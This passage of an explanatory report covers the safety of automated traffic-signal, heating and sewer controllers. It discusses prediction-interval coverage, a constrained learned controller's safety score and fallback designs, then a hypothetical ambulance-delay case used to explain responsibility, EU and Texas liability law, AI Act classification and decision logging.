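If the next error comes from the same conditions as the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest, so the interval has 90 percent coverage. This coverage holds for any forecasting method, although a poor forecast gives a wide interval. A controller can choose a more cautious plan when the interval is wide.

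The coverage can fail when conditions change. If a bridge closes and every error triples, the interval covers only errors that would have been 4 cars or fewer before the closure. If 40 of the 99 past errors were that small, coverage drops to about 40 percent.

An average can also hide low coverage in unusual conditions. If coverage is 93 percent in ordinary hours and 33 percent in the one hour in 20 when something unusual happens, average coverage is still 90 percent.

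Chandra and colleagues use a known remedy that adjusts the target after every forecast:

new miss rate = old miss rate + 0.05 × (0.10 − miss)

Here, "miss" is 1 if the true value fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. After one miss, the permitted miss rate falls from 0.10 to 0.055, so the next interval is wider. Each hit raises the rate by 0.005, so nine hits cancel one miss. (The paper's appendix has the sign reversed, which would narrow the interval after a miss.)

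The method reached 91.4 percent coverage on the Beijing data, against a target of 90. But it controls only the long-run average, so the first forecasts after the bridge closes can still be wrong. After three misses in a row, the permitted miss rate is below zero and the interval has to include every possible value, which makes it correct but useless for choosing a signal plan. Faster adjustment does not solve the problem. Raising the factor from 0.05 to 0.20 made the intervals swing widely and reduced coverage to 87.8 percent.

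### A safety score of 95.2 percent

The preprint also describes a controller trained for 16 simulated junctions and reports its safety score. The score, which does not measure crashes, is the share of simulated episodes in which the controller never broke any of three limits: an average queue of at most 50 vehicles per junction, a longest wait of at most 120 seconds, and throughput of at least 80 percent of a baseline.

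Before each action, the software predicts the next traffic state and calculates a number that rises as traffic moves away from an uncongested state. If traffic is already over a limit, an acceptable action must lower this number. Under a hard constraint, the software adjusts any action that fails this test, while a soft constraint only reduces the reward during training.

| Constraint | Safety score | Reward |
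|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 16.2 |
| Soft, low penalty | 85.3% | 15.8 |
| Soft, high penalty | 91.2% | 15.4 |
| Hard | 95.2% | 15.1 |

The hard constraint cut the share of episodes with a violation from 28.6 to 4.8 percent and lowered the reward by about 7 percent. That seems worthwhile, although the high soft penalty achieved most of the same benefit. Max pressure, which needs no training, scored 72 percent, about the same as the learned controller without a constraint.

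Even with the hard constraint, one episode in 21 broke a limit. This may be because the published algorithm adjusts a rejected action a fixed number of times and then uses the result without checking it again.

The accompanying proof requires the prediction error to stay below a threshold. Chandra and colleagues measured an average error of 0.074 and calculated a threshold of 0.089. The derivation divides the threshold by the average size of the traffic state, but the final formula omits this step. If that size is more than about 1.2, the measured error is too large for the proof to apply. The error was measured on simulated traffic similar to the training data, so it could be much higher after a crash or during a power cut.

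### Choosing a fallback

When a monitor finds a problem, the system needs a fallback, and each possible fallback has its own risks:

| Fallback | What it prevents | What it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Flashing red on every approach | Conflicting greens | Long queues, and no protected time for pedestrians |
| Last valid timing plan | A standstill when detectors or the network fail | Badly timed greens in unusual traffic |
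| Heating at a minimum temperature | Frozen pipes and dangerous cold | Continued heating by a faulty heater |
| Sewer gate left open | Flooding upstream | Overflow downstream |
| Sewer gate left closed | Overflow downstream | Flooding upstream |

The right fallback depends on what has failed. If a load switch is stuck on green, no timing plan is safe, so flashing red is better. If only the detectors have failed, flashing red would cause needless queues. In the detector tests in Bullhead City, an ordinary fixed-time plan kept traffic moving after the learned controller broke down.

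During maintenance, TxDOT allows flashing yellow instead of red for a main street with much more traffic than the side street. Traffic there then flows better, but TxDOT warns that mixed colours can go against what drivers expect. A driver at a flashing red might assume that the cross traffic has to stop too.

Switching a device off is not always safe. The room in the earlier heating example cools by a tenth of the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature every hour. With the heater off and 0 degrees outside, it cools from 20 degrees to about 7 in ten hours. Running the heater at 0.6 kW would keep it at 12 degrees.

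If the temperature sensor fails, the system cannot hold a minimum temperature. It could run the heater at a steady 0.6 kW, but this only keeps the room 12 degrees warmer than outside, so the room would be at 2 degrees when it is −10 outside. A second sensor would be better. If the heater is smoking, the only sensible choice is to switch it off.

Engineers have to compare the damage on both sides of a sewer gate to decide whether it should open or close when its controller fails. If a closed gate would back water up into basements, it should probably open, even if some sewage reaches the river. A gate that keeps a flooded river out of the sewers should close. Either gate needs a weight, a spring or stored power to reach the chosen position in a power cut.

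The system also needs a rule for when to leave the fallback. If a detector keeps failing and recovering, the signals could keep switching in and out of the fallback and lose coordination with neighbouring signals each time. Requiring 15 minutes of normal readings before the signals leave the fallback would prevent most of this switching.

### Can a person take over in time?

A person can also act as a fallback if there is enough warning. An operator in a traffic centre has to notice the alarm, find the junction on a camera, work out what is wrong and send a command. If that takes two minutes, it is far too slow for conflicting green lights, but fast enough for a badly timed signal plan or a rainwater tank that will overflow in half an hour.

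Operators' workload depends on how many alarms arrive at once. Suppose a city has 900 signals and each raises one alarm a month. At two minutes per alarm, the roughly 30 alarms a day take an hour to handle. If a storm triggers 200 alarms within ten minutes, three operators need more than two hours to clear them. Waymo's remote staff fell behind in a similar way during the San Francisco power cut. Sorting alarms by danger would help, as would a fallback that keeps each junction safe until an operator responds.

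Better automation also gives operators less practice at taking over. If a team of 12 operators handles six serious takeovers a year, each operator gets one every two years on average, and by then the software may have changed. Regular drills can make up for some of this. A city could also have operators run a few junctions by hand at quiet times, although this is poor preparation for chaotic traffic.

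A person assigned to intervene may fail to do so. In March 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over if needed, had been looking at her phone.

The traffic-signal trials and city figures described earlier offer little evidence on whether people intervene correctly. Boston's count of real-time adjustments does not show how many helped. The published results of the Traffic-R1 trial do not show how often the supervising experts corrected the model or whether they were right.

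A useful record would include the cases where nobody intervened. Suppose 20 of 100 alarms are real, and an operator acts on 18 of those and on 30 of the 80 false ones. The operator catches 90 percent of the real problems, but 30 of the 48 interventions are unnecessary, and some may make traffic worse. To check whether they do, engineers could save the traffic conditions at each alarm and simulate both the controller's command and the operator's.

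## Who is responsible when an automated decision does harm?

Several parties usually share responsibility for a harmful automated decision, because one company designs the controller, another installs it and a city decides how quickly to repair it. Philosophers disagree about whether learning systems can cause harm that nobody is to blame for. Courts mostly decide who has to pay, which depends heavily on whether the victim sues a company or a city.

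### One ambulance and five parties

Suppose a city has an adaptive signal where a side street meets a main road. To stop faulty transmitters from disrupting traffic, the supplier's software accepts a pre-emption request only if a wire loop on the same approach also registers a vehicle. The loop breaks and reports an empty road. Nine days later, an ambulance comes up the side street with a patient who is bleeding heavily. The software rejects its request, and the main road stays green for four more minutes. Ambulance crews may usually pass a red light with care, but ten cars block the only lane ahead and cannot pull over. The patient survives with brain damage.

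| Party | What it knew | What it controlled |
|---|---|---|
| City | Loops often fail | The choice of system and a 14-day deadline for repairing loops |
| Supplier | A dead loop blocks pre-emption, as its manual mentions | The software, which it can update remotely |
| Installer | The manual's instructions | The settings, including one that ignores a faulty loop, which it left off |
| Maintenance contractor | This loop had been dead for nine days | The order of repairs within the city's deadline |
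| Duty operator | The junction had raised one of 60 alarms that evening | A manual green light |

Any one of the five could have prevented the delay, and none of them intended it.

### Many hands

When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. He wanted to judge each person by their own contribution, and to ask whether ignorance or compulsion excuses it. He rejected the two easiest answers, which are to blame whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole.

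On that test, the supplier cannot excuse itself by saying that the installer could also have prevented the delay. The contractor has a better excuse, because nobody had told it that pre-emption depended on the loop. Ignorance is a weaker excuse for the city official who set one deadline for all loops, because the official could have asked which ones mattered to ambulances.

Helen Nissenbaum (1996), in *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, described the problem in software and identified three other barriers to accountability. People treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of software while refusing liability for it. One remedy she proposed was strict liability, under which a producer pays for harm from a defective product even if nobody can prove the producer was careless.

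### Does learning create a responsibility gap?

Andreas Matthias (2004) argued in *The Responsibility Gap* that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can know and control it well enough. Neither the maker nor the operator of a machine that learns can fully predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed.

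The ambulance case leaves no responsibility gap, because a programmer wrote the rule that rejected the request. Matthias's argument would be stronger if a trained controller had learned to ignore any approach whose detector reports no traffic, since nobody would have chosen that behaviour. But detectors fail often, and engineers can simulate a dead one in minutes, as in the Bullhead City tests. A supplier that skipped this test is responsible for not knowing how its controller would respond. The gap would remain only for failures that reasonable testing could not reveal.

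Daniel Tigard (2021) goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. He argues that responsibility comes in several forms, so if one is missing, others may still be present. In the ambulance case, no single party has to take on every form. The supplier's engineers can explain the rule, the city can apologise and change its deadline, and an insurer can pay.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps*, Peter Königs (2022) asks those who believe in the responsibility gap to say when it arises and why it would be bad. If the patient receives compensation and the supplier corrects the software, the gap may do little practical harm. The patient might still want someone to admit having wronged them, which an insurance payment does not provide. This is a real loss, but people also suffer it after accidents with ordinary machines.

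### Blaming the nearest person

An investigator who starts with the traffic centre's log will find an alarm that the duty operator did not open. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) warns against stopping there in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails, which protects the system's reputation and its makers.

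Criminal proceedings after the fatal Uber crash in Tempe partly followed this pattern. A prosecutor found no basis in 2019 for charging the company, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The operator had been looking at a phone, so some of that blame was deserved. The operator in the ambulance case has a much better defence, because the alarm was one of 60 and did not mention an ambulance.

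In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) set two conditions for meaningful human control, which engineers can check before an accident. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

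The signal fails the first condition because a broken loop outweighed an ambulance's request. It may pass the second, the tracing condition, since a supplier's engineer knew that the signal depended on the loop. But the engineer did not know this loop was broken, and the contractor who did know was unaware of why it mattered. The tracing condition would be more useful here if it required one person to know both facts. The city could meet that stricter condition by marking the loops that affect ambulances on its repair list.

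### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) puts Nissenbaum's remedy into law for software. It covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 directive it replaces. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the published wording from "after 9 December" to "after 8 December".

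Software now counts as a product whether it runs in a roadside cabinet or on the supplier's server. A digital service that a product needs for one of its functions also counts if the manufacturer controls that service. Free, non-commercial open-source software is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product can be liable for defects in the software.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider foreseeable misuse, the effects of other connected products, and any ability the product has to keep learning. A warning does not make a defective product safe, so the note in the supplier's manual is a weak defence. Internet providers are not liable under these rules for a lost connection, but a device that becomes dangerous when it loses its connection may be defective.

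The patient's lawyers would argue that people can expect pre-emption to keep working when one loop breaks. The supplier would reply that its signal injured no one and only delayed help. In the patient's favour, courts must consider whether a product meant to prevent damage, such as a smoke alarm, failed to do so. Pre-emption arguably has that purpose, although no court seems to have decided this yet.

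Manufacturers can normally escape liability if a defect probably arose after the sale. That defence does not apply to defects in software, updates or related services that the manufacturer still controls. The supplier therefore cannot escape liability by arguing that it added the confirmation rule in a later update. The installer's mistake does not reduce what the supplier owes the patient either, though the supplier may try to recover part of the money from the installer under national law.

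A city that writes its own signal software could count as a manufacturer too, because the definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. The European Union's rules specifically include products made for a publicly funded service. A contractor who only repairs a signal is not a manufacturer, but one who substantially modifies it and puts it back into service may be.

Time limits could prevent some people harmed by defective street equipment from suing. A victim has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the responsible company, but the right normally ends ten years after the product entered the market, and a signal cabinet can stay in the street longer than that. A substantial modification restarts the ten years, but ordinary software updates do not. The limit is 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

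### Proving what happened inside the software

The patient still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link. If the claim is plausible, the court can order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence and may require the supplier to present it in an understandable form. This evidence could include the detector log, the rejected request and the supplier's test results. Trade secrets remain protected, but they do not automatically justify a refusal.

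The court presumes a defect if the supplier fails to disclose this evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such harm, or if it obviously malfunctions in normal use. These safety rules may include duties to keep logs, such as those in the EU AI Act. The supplier can rebut any of these presumptions.

A further presumption helps claimants when proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical or scientific complexity. They then have to show only that the defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. This could decide the ambulance case, where the hardest question is medical.

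Suppose that 70 of 100 such patients recover fully if they reach hospital on time, but only 30 do if they arrive four minutes late. Of the 70 late patients who don't recover fully, 30 would not have done so even if they had arrived on time, and the delay harmed the other 40. The chance that the delay caused this patient's injury is therefore 40 ÷ 70, or 57 percent.

German courts normally require something close to certainty, so 57 percent would not be enough. It might be enough under a standard of "likely", if that means more likely than not. If the delay had reduced the recovery rate only from 70 to 50 percent, the chance would be 20 ÷ 50, or 40 percent, and the patient would probably lose under either standard. Courts still have to decide whether uncertainty about a delayed ambulance counts as an excessive difficulty. One of the European Union's examples of a complex causal link, the link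 between a medicine and a later illness, is fairly similar to this case.

### Unfinished national laws

All 27 member states had to adopt national laws by 9 December 2026. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, listed Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished and found no known public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany published its law on 27 October. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), although the responsible department had said it would meet the deadline.

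Victims can be hurt when a country is late in adopting a directive into national law, because a directive does not by itself let one private party sue another. A Spanish patient could ask the court to read existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, or seek damages from the state for the delay.

National versions also differ. Reed Smith reports that the Finnish and Swedish proposals set a lower threshold for difficulties of proof. Finland will also keep manufacturers liable for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time, whereas Germany generally will not.

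Germany went further on disclosure by extending it to third parties. At a parliamentary hearing in April, the law professor Gerhard Wagner had doubted that national lawmakers had the power to do this, according to the Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026). The chamber of industry and commerce wanted more protection for trade secrets, while the consumer federation wanted disclosure before a lawsuit starts. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) lists suppliers, software providers and market surveillance authorities among those who may have to provide evidence. If the patient sued only the signal's supplier, the court might therefore also obtain the maintenance contractor's repair records. A third party's refusal can lead to penalties but does not create a presumption against the supplier.

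None of this makes it easier to prove that an installer or operator was careless. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help with such claims. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and the AI's output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. National law therefore still governs claims based on carelessness.

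### Suing a city in Texas or Germany

A Texas city is immune from claims for damages unless a statute makes an exception. The Texas Tort Claims Act makes a limited one for traffic signals. A city can be liable if it knew a signal was malfunctioning and did not correct the problem within a reasonable time, but not for its initial decision about where to install a signal. Its liability for injury is limited to $250,000 per person.

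The Texas Supreme Court interprets this exception narrowly. *State v. Gonzalez* (2002) concerned a fatal crash at a junction where vandals had repeatedly removed the stop signs. The court held that knowing about the earlier thefts was not the same as knowing that a sign was missing that day. In the ambulance case, the patient has a better argument because the city's contractor had known about this loop for nine days.

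*City of Dallas v. Sanchez* (2016) is a bigger obstacle. A man died of an overdose after his emergency call was cut off, and his parents blamed a faulty phone system. The court held that the fault was too remote a cause of his death and dismissed the claim. Lawyers for the city with the broken loop would make the same argument about a patient who was already bleeding when the signal failed.

German law has no general immunity of this kind. Under the Basic Law and section 839 of the Civil Code, the state or city is liable when an official carelessly breaches a duty owed to the victim. If the official was only careless, the city can in principle refer the victim to another liable party, such as the supplier, although courts have narrowed this rule for road safety.

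Some victims do not need to prove carelessness. In 1986, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held the authority liable without fault for a collision in North Rhine-Westphalia, after a malfunction had given conflicting traffic a green light. The court applied a state law on unlawful official measures. The ambulance case might come out differently, because a long red light does not signal anyone to enter a dangerous junction, and not every German state has such a law.

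Both legal systems give the duty operator some protection from having to pay. In Germany, the city can recover money from an employee only if the employee acted intentionally or with gross negligence. In Texas, anyone who sues the city can no longer bring a claim against its employee over the same matter. Neither rule prevents an employer from disciplining the operator.

German contractors may have similar protection. In a 2019 case, a private company's workers had badly fastened a road sign while carrying out an authority's order. The Federal Court of Justice treated the workers as public officials for liability purposes, so the victim could not claim from them personally. If courts extended this reasoning to signal repairs, the patient would have to claim from the city for the contractor's mistake as well.

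### What the ambulance patient could recover

This comparison assumes that the supplier placed its product on the German market after the new rules took effect.

| Possible defendant | In Germany | In Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Full compensation, if the court finds a defect and accepts the medical link | Depends on Texas product and negligence law |
| City | Compensation, if its staff carelessly left the risk in place and this caused the injury | At most $250,000, and probably nothing after *Sanchez* |
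| Installer and maintenance contractor | Perhaps nothing directly, if the court treats them as acting for the city | Compensation, if they owed the patient a duty and their carelessness caused the injury |
| Duty operator | Nothing | Nothing, if the patient sues the city |

The patient cannot collect compensation twice for the same loss. In Germany, the supplier's payment would cover medical costs, lost income and, as far as national law allows, pain and suffering. The new rules compensate only natural persons, so the ambulance service could not claim its own losses under them, but a health insurer that has taken over the patient's claim could recover what it paid.

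### A heating failure at home

The Dutch explainer *Wist een software-update je foto's?* (Welingelichte Kringen, 2026) introduces the new rules with the example of a smart thermostat that leaves the heating on after an update. An update can also switch the heating off, as happened to Nest customers in 2016. Suppose an update does this to a thermostat sold in Germany in 2027, and a frozen pipe bursts while the family is away.

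| Loss | Amount | Can the family recover it from the thermostat's supplier? |
|---|---|---|
| Floor and walls | €8,000 | Yes |
| Hotel while the floor dries | €600 | Yes, because the water damage made it necessary |
| Laptop for private use and work | €900 | Yes |
| Restoring clients' files | €700 | No, because the data served professional purposes |
| Thermostat | €200 | No, though the seller may owe a repair or refund |
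| Electricity for spare heaters | €100 | Probably not, because it did not result from the water damage |

The family recovers €9,500 of its €10,500. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) notes that the new rules also remove the old €500 threshold for property damage. If the heating had stayed on instead, the family's only loss would have been a higher gas bill, and these rules do not cover purely financial losses. If someone had become ill in the cold, the supplier would also have owed compensation for the illness.

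This claim is much easier to prove than the ambulance patient's. A thermostat that stops working after an update has obviously malfunctioned, so the court may presume a defect without anyone explaining the software. A burst pipe is also a typical result of lost heating. The supplier might pay less if the family had carelessly ignored an earlier update that would have prevented the failure.

Contract terms cannot remove this liability. After the Nest failure, The New York Times reported that Nest's terms required customers to go to arbitration and barred class actions. In *Darisse v. Nest Labs* (2016), buyers sued over a different complaint, that the thermostat's own heat distorted its temperature readings. A federal judge in California refused to let them proceed as a class, and few people would pay for their own lawsuit over a $250 thermostat.

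A family whose thermostat was installed before 9 December 2026 generally remains under the old rules, unless a later update changes the device so much that it counts as a new product. The new EU rules do not apply in the UK, except in Northern Ireland, whose post-Brexit arrangements require it to adopt them. In Britain, the Law Commission has proposed treating software as a product, but its consultation runs until 14 January 2027 and it expects to report in late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026).

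## What must operators document, disclose and investigate?

The ambulance patient would need the signal's records to prove almost anything in court, but few laws yet require operators to keep them. From 2 December 2027, the European Union's AI Act will require logs and other safeguards for some AI used in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. These requirements will apply only to AI that counts as a safety component and, on the European Commission's reading, only where a government has designated the operator as critical. South Korea already imposes lighter duties, while the United States relies mainly on voluntary guidance.

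### Is a traffic optimiser a safety component?

The AI Act of 2024 places most of its duties on "high-risk" AI. Its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes safety components in the management and operation of road traffic and the four kinds of supply. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. According to the official text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component now qualifies if it meets either of two tests:

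- Its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property.
- Its failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property.

The Omnibus also excludes AI used solely for non-safety purposes such as performance optimisation, efficiency or convenience, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. This exception does not mention property, so an optimiser whose failure could damage only property may stay outside the rules.

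A supplier has some control over the first test, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lets the supplier determine the intended purpose. The second test is harder to avoid, because software sold purely to shorten queues can still freeze with the main road on green while an ambulance waits on the side street.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat software as high-risk if it monitors traffic and adjusts the lights itself, but not if it only analyses traffic flow. Green Light would therefore not be high-risk, because engineers decide whether to apply its suggestions. Formally, a system whose proposals an official approves every nine seconds would also fall outside the category.

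The Commission wants regulators to consider whether a backup would prevent the harm, so a supplier could argue that the conflict monitor already prevents the most dangerous failures. But a conflict monitor does nothing to prevent gridlock or a blocked ambulance, and the Commission mentions both as possible results of a faulty traffic control system.

The Commission published this non-binding draft in May, before the new definition took effect. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

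The Act also does not cover software that only follows rules written by people. An ordinary actuated signal with the same faulty loop rule would delay the ambulance just as long, but none of these duties would apply to it.

### Water, gas, heating and electricity

The Commission's examples for the other sectors are less consistent:

| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Water | A pressure sensor in a monitoring system; software that predicts sewer overflows affecting drinking water | No example |
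| Gas | No example | Software that predicts when a pipeline needs maintenance, if separate safety systems keep working |
| Heating | No example | Patrol robots in a heating plant that can only detect problems |
| Electricity | Software that detects anomalies to support decisions on load, grid stability or shutdown | Demand forecasts; software that warns the control centre of a likely power cut |

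In one electricity example, software that detects anomalies to support an operator's decisions is high-risk. In another, anomaly detection is not high-risk because a human operator checks the results. A grid company could describe the same product either way. The examples also leave unclear whether a system like South Bend's, which moves sewer gates by itself, is high-risk. It probably would be if a wrong command could push sewage into basements, because that would endanger health.

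"Heating" here means district heating, in which a central plant supplies many buildings, so it excludes household thermostats. "Electricity" includes demand response, so a company that switches 100,000 heaters on and off could be covered if its software is a safety component and its government has designated the company as critical.

### A duty that depends on a confidential list

That designation comes from a separate EU law on the resilience of essential services, which gave member states until 17 July 2026 to identify their critical operators. The Commission interprets AI in infrastructure as high-risk only if a designated operator uses it. The duties could therefore apply in one city but not in a neighbouring city that runs identical traffic-signal software.

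An operator may keep its designation secret, even from its supplier. The Commission argues that the rules can still work, because suppliers may choose to meet the high-risk requirements for every customer, and an operator can demand compliance in a contract without giving the reason. But a resident might not be able to find out whether the rules cover the local traffic signals.

### What the supplier and the operator must do

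The supplier must assess and reduce risks throughout the product's life, use suitable training data, write technical documentation, and build the system to record events automatically. It must also design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it. The Act sets no minimum accuracy. The supplier measures the system's accuracy and states it in the instructions.

The operator has to follow those instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, watch for problems and keep the logs for at least six months. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. Each country decides whether its public bodies can be fined, so a city might face no fine.

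Technical standards are supposed to turn these general duties into specific tests. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in an update from October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management, had appeared. The lack of standards was one reason for postponing the rules from August 2026.

Many systems will have even longer to comply. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* explains that the Act does not apply to systems already in use before 2 December 2027 unless their design changes significantly, but that public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A city that installs a learned signal controller in November 2027 therefore has almost three years to comply, while a private water company that installs new software the same month might never have to. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026)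 adds that the test applies to each type and model, so a supplier could presumably keep selling an unchanged older model.

### Three exemptions from public scrutiny

The 2024 text of the Act exempts critical infrastructure from three duties that apply to most other high-risk uses in Annex III:

- Under Article 27, public bodies and private providers of public services must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they use the system.
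- Under Article 49, suppliers and public authorities must register in an EU database. Infrastructure systems go into national registers instead.
- Under Article 86, a person can demand an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them.

The Omnibus left the first two exemptions in place. The Future of Life Institute's copy shows that the Omnibus changed only the template and cross-references in Article 27 and did not amend Article 49.

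The case for secrecy is strongest for the database. If a public list showed which software runs each pumping station, someone who discovered a flaw in one of those programs could use the list to find every station to attack. A detailed explanation of why a pre-emption request was rejected could similarly show how to block the next one.

That argument doesn't justify the exemption from the rights assessment, because a city could send its assessment to a regulator without publishing it. The assessment would cover questions engineers often leave out, such as how long pedestrians wait or whether a poorer district has fewer sensors. It would take staff time and might reveal no problems with a pump that serves everyone equally, but the queues that grew on side streets in Florida suggest it would reveal some with traffic signals.

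A city could also publish a system's purpose, objective, limits on waiting times and test results while withholding software versions and network details. An attacker would gain little from knowing that a signal counts cars rather than people.

The right to an explanation would probably matter less at a junction than in a home, because a long red light rarely has a legal or similarly significant effect, while a locked thermostat in a heatwave might. But a customer in the EU could not use Article 86 to get an explanation for the locked thermostat. If the utility's software counts as infrastructure, it is exempt, and if it doesn't, it is probably not on the high-risk list.

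### Which home devices are covered?

A home device can be high-risk by a different route, which takes effect on 2 August 2028. This route applies if the AI is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU product laws, or is itself such a product, and in either case an outside body must check the product's safety. *Draft European Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, from Malta's data protection regulator (IDPC), describes both routes.

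Most smart-home equipment will not qualify as high-risk. Under the Omnibus, an outside check required only for radio interference does not count, so a Wi-Fi thermostat does not become high-risk because of its antenna. A gas boiler that uses AI to detect a failed flame probably would qualify, because gas appliances need an outside safety check and the AI is there to prevent an explosion. For machinery, which may include some motorised gates and doors, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) requires the Commission to add AI safety requirements to the machinery rules themselves.

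A language-model agent that controls the lights is not high-risk under either route, but users must be told that they are dealing with AI.

Other laws cover far more of the home. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation has required consumer products to be safe since December 2024, and manufacturers must report serious accidents. The Cyber Resilience Act covers almost any device that connects to a network. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report security flaws that attackers are using, with a first warning within 24 hours. From December 2027, they must also design products securely and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Smart locks, security cameras and alarm systems face stricter checks. These rules would help protect a lock from hackers, but they wouldn't stop it from correctly following the household's night rule during a fire.

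### South Korea and the United States

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It counts AI as "high-impact" when it can seriously affect life, safety or rights in areas that include energy supply, drinking water and the operation of transport systems. Companies must plan how to manage risks and protect users, explain results as far as is technically possible, have people supervise the system, and keep documents showing that they did so. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which a large supplier could treat as a minor cost. The government also announced a grace period of at least a year before it imposes any fines.

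The United States has no comparable federal law for cities and utilities. In April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to apply extra safeguards to high-impact AI, including AI that controls safety-critical infrastructure, but the instruction does not bind city traffic departments. A 2025 Montana law requires a risk management policy where AI controls critical infrastructure.

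The most relevant national guidance is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued with eight other agencies, representing seven countries in all. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps and signal cabinets. CISA and its partners warn about models that drift over time and safety processes that are bypassed.

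A water utility could face both problems. Its software may have been trained on pump flows recorded when the pipes were new. As deposits narrow the pipes, the same pump moves less water, and the forecasts become too optimistic. If an old pressure alarm then keeps interrupting the software's plan, staff who trust the software may switch the alarm off. The guidance is voluntary, but a utility can make it binding on a supplier by writing it into the contract.

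### What city registers contain

Some cities publish information about their algorithms before a law requires it. Amsterdam and Helsinki launched public registers in September 2020. A typical entry describes the system's purpose, the data it uses and how it processes them, its risks, and how people supervise it. Amsterdam's first entries included software that checks parked cars' number plates and software that sorts complaints about public spaces. Helsinki's included several chatbots.

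Residents can use a register to find out that a system exists and whom to ask about it, but not what happened at a particular junction on a particular evening. Departments that write the entries for their own systems are also unlikely to dwell on failures.

Registers can also be very incomplete. In 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems in the Dutch central government and found that only about 5 percent were in the national algorithm register. That audit did not cover cities, but it shows why registers need to be checked against purchasing records and the equipment in use.

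### A log that can reconstruct a decision

A useful log lets an investigator work out what the controller received, what it was allowed to do, what it did and what happened next. For the ambulance case, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Place and time | Junction 214, 18:42:10, clock checked against GPS time at 18:00 |
| Inputs | Pre-emption request from an eastbound ambulance; eastbound loop reports no vehicle and has not changed for nine days |
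| Software | Controller version 5.2, settings file 88, "ignore faulty loop" switched off |
| Active constraints | Minimum greens already met; pre-emption needs confirmation from the loop |
| Command | Keep phases 2 and 6 green; reject the request because the loop reports no vehicle |
| Override | None; alarm raised at 18:42:11, not opened |
| Outcome | Side-street green at 18:46:10; ambulance crosses at 18:46:35 |

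Many traffic logs would record only that phases 2 and 6 stayed green, which looks normal. The rejected request matters most here, so the controller has to record the commands it rejects as well as those it carries out.

An engineer can check the record by feeding the same inputs to the same version of the software. If the software gives the same command as before, the engineer can switch on "ignore faulty loop" and run it again. If the ambulance now gets a green light, the setting was a cause of the delay.

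Operators need to log more for learned controllers. The eight-phase controller described earlier picks its phases partly at random, so its log must also store the probabilities and the random number it used. For a language-model agent, the operator needs the full text the model received, including any incident reports, and the exact model version. If the model runs on a supplier's server and the supplier withdraws that version, nobody can repeat the test.

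If each of 900 junctions writes a 500-byte record every second, the city collects about 39 gigabytes a day, or 7 terabytes in six months, which it can afford to store. But six months may be too short, because the patient has three years to sue. A city could keep routine records for six months and those around alarms, overrides and emergency requests for much longer. Household logs need more care because they also show when people sleep and go out.

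### Getting the records from the supplier

A city often cannot produce such a record by itself, because the supplier holds the data and treats the software as a trade secret. An investigator usually needs the inputs, settings, version and command, which reveal much less about how the product works than source code does. Companies have a fair reason to protect source code that took years to write, and an investigator would learn little about a trained network from it.

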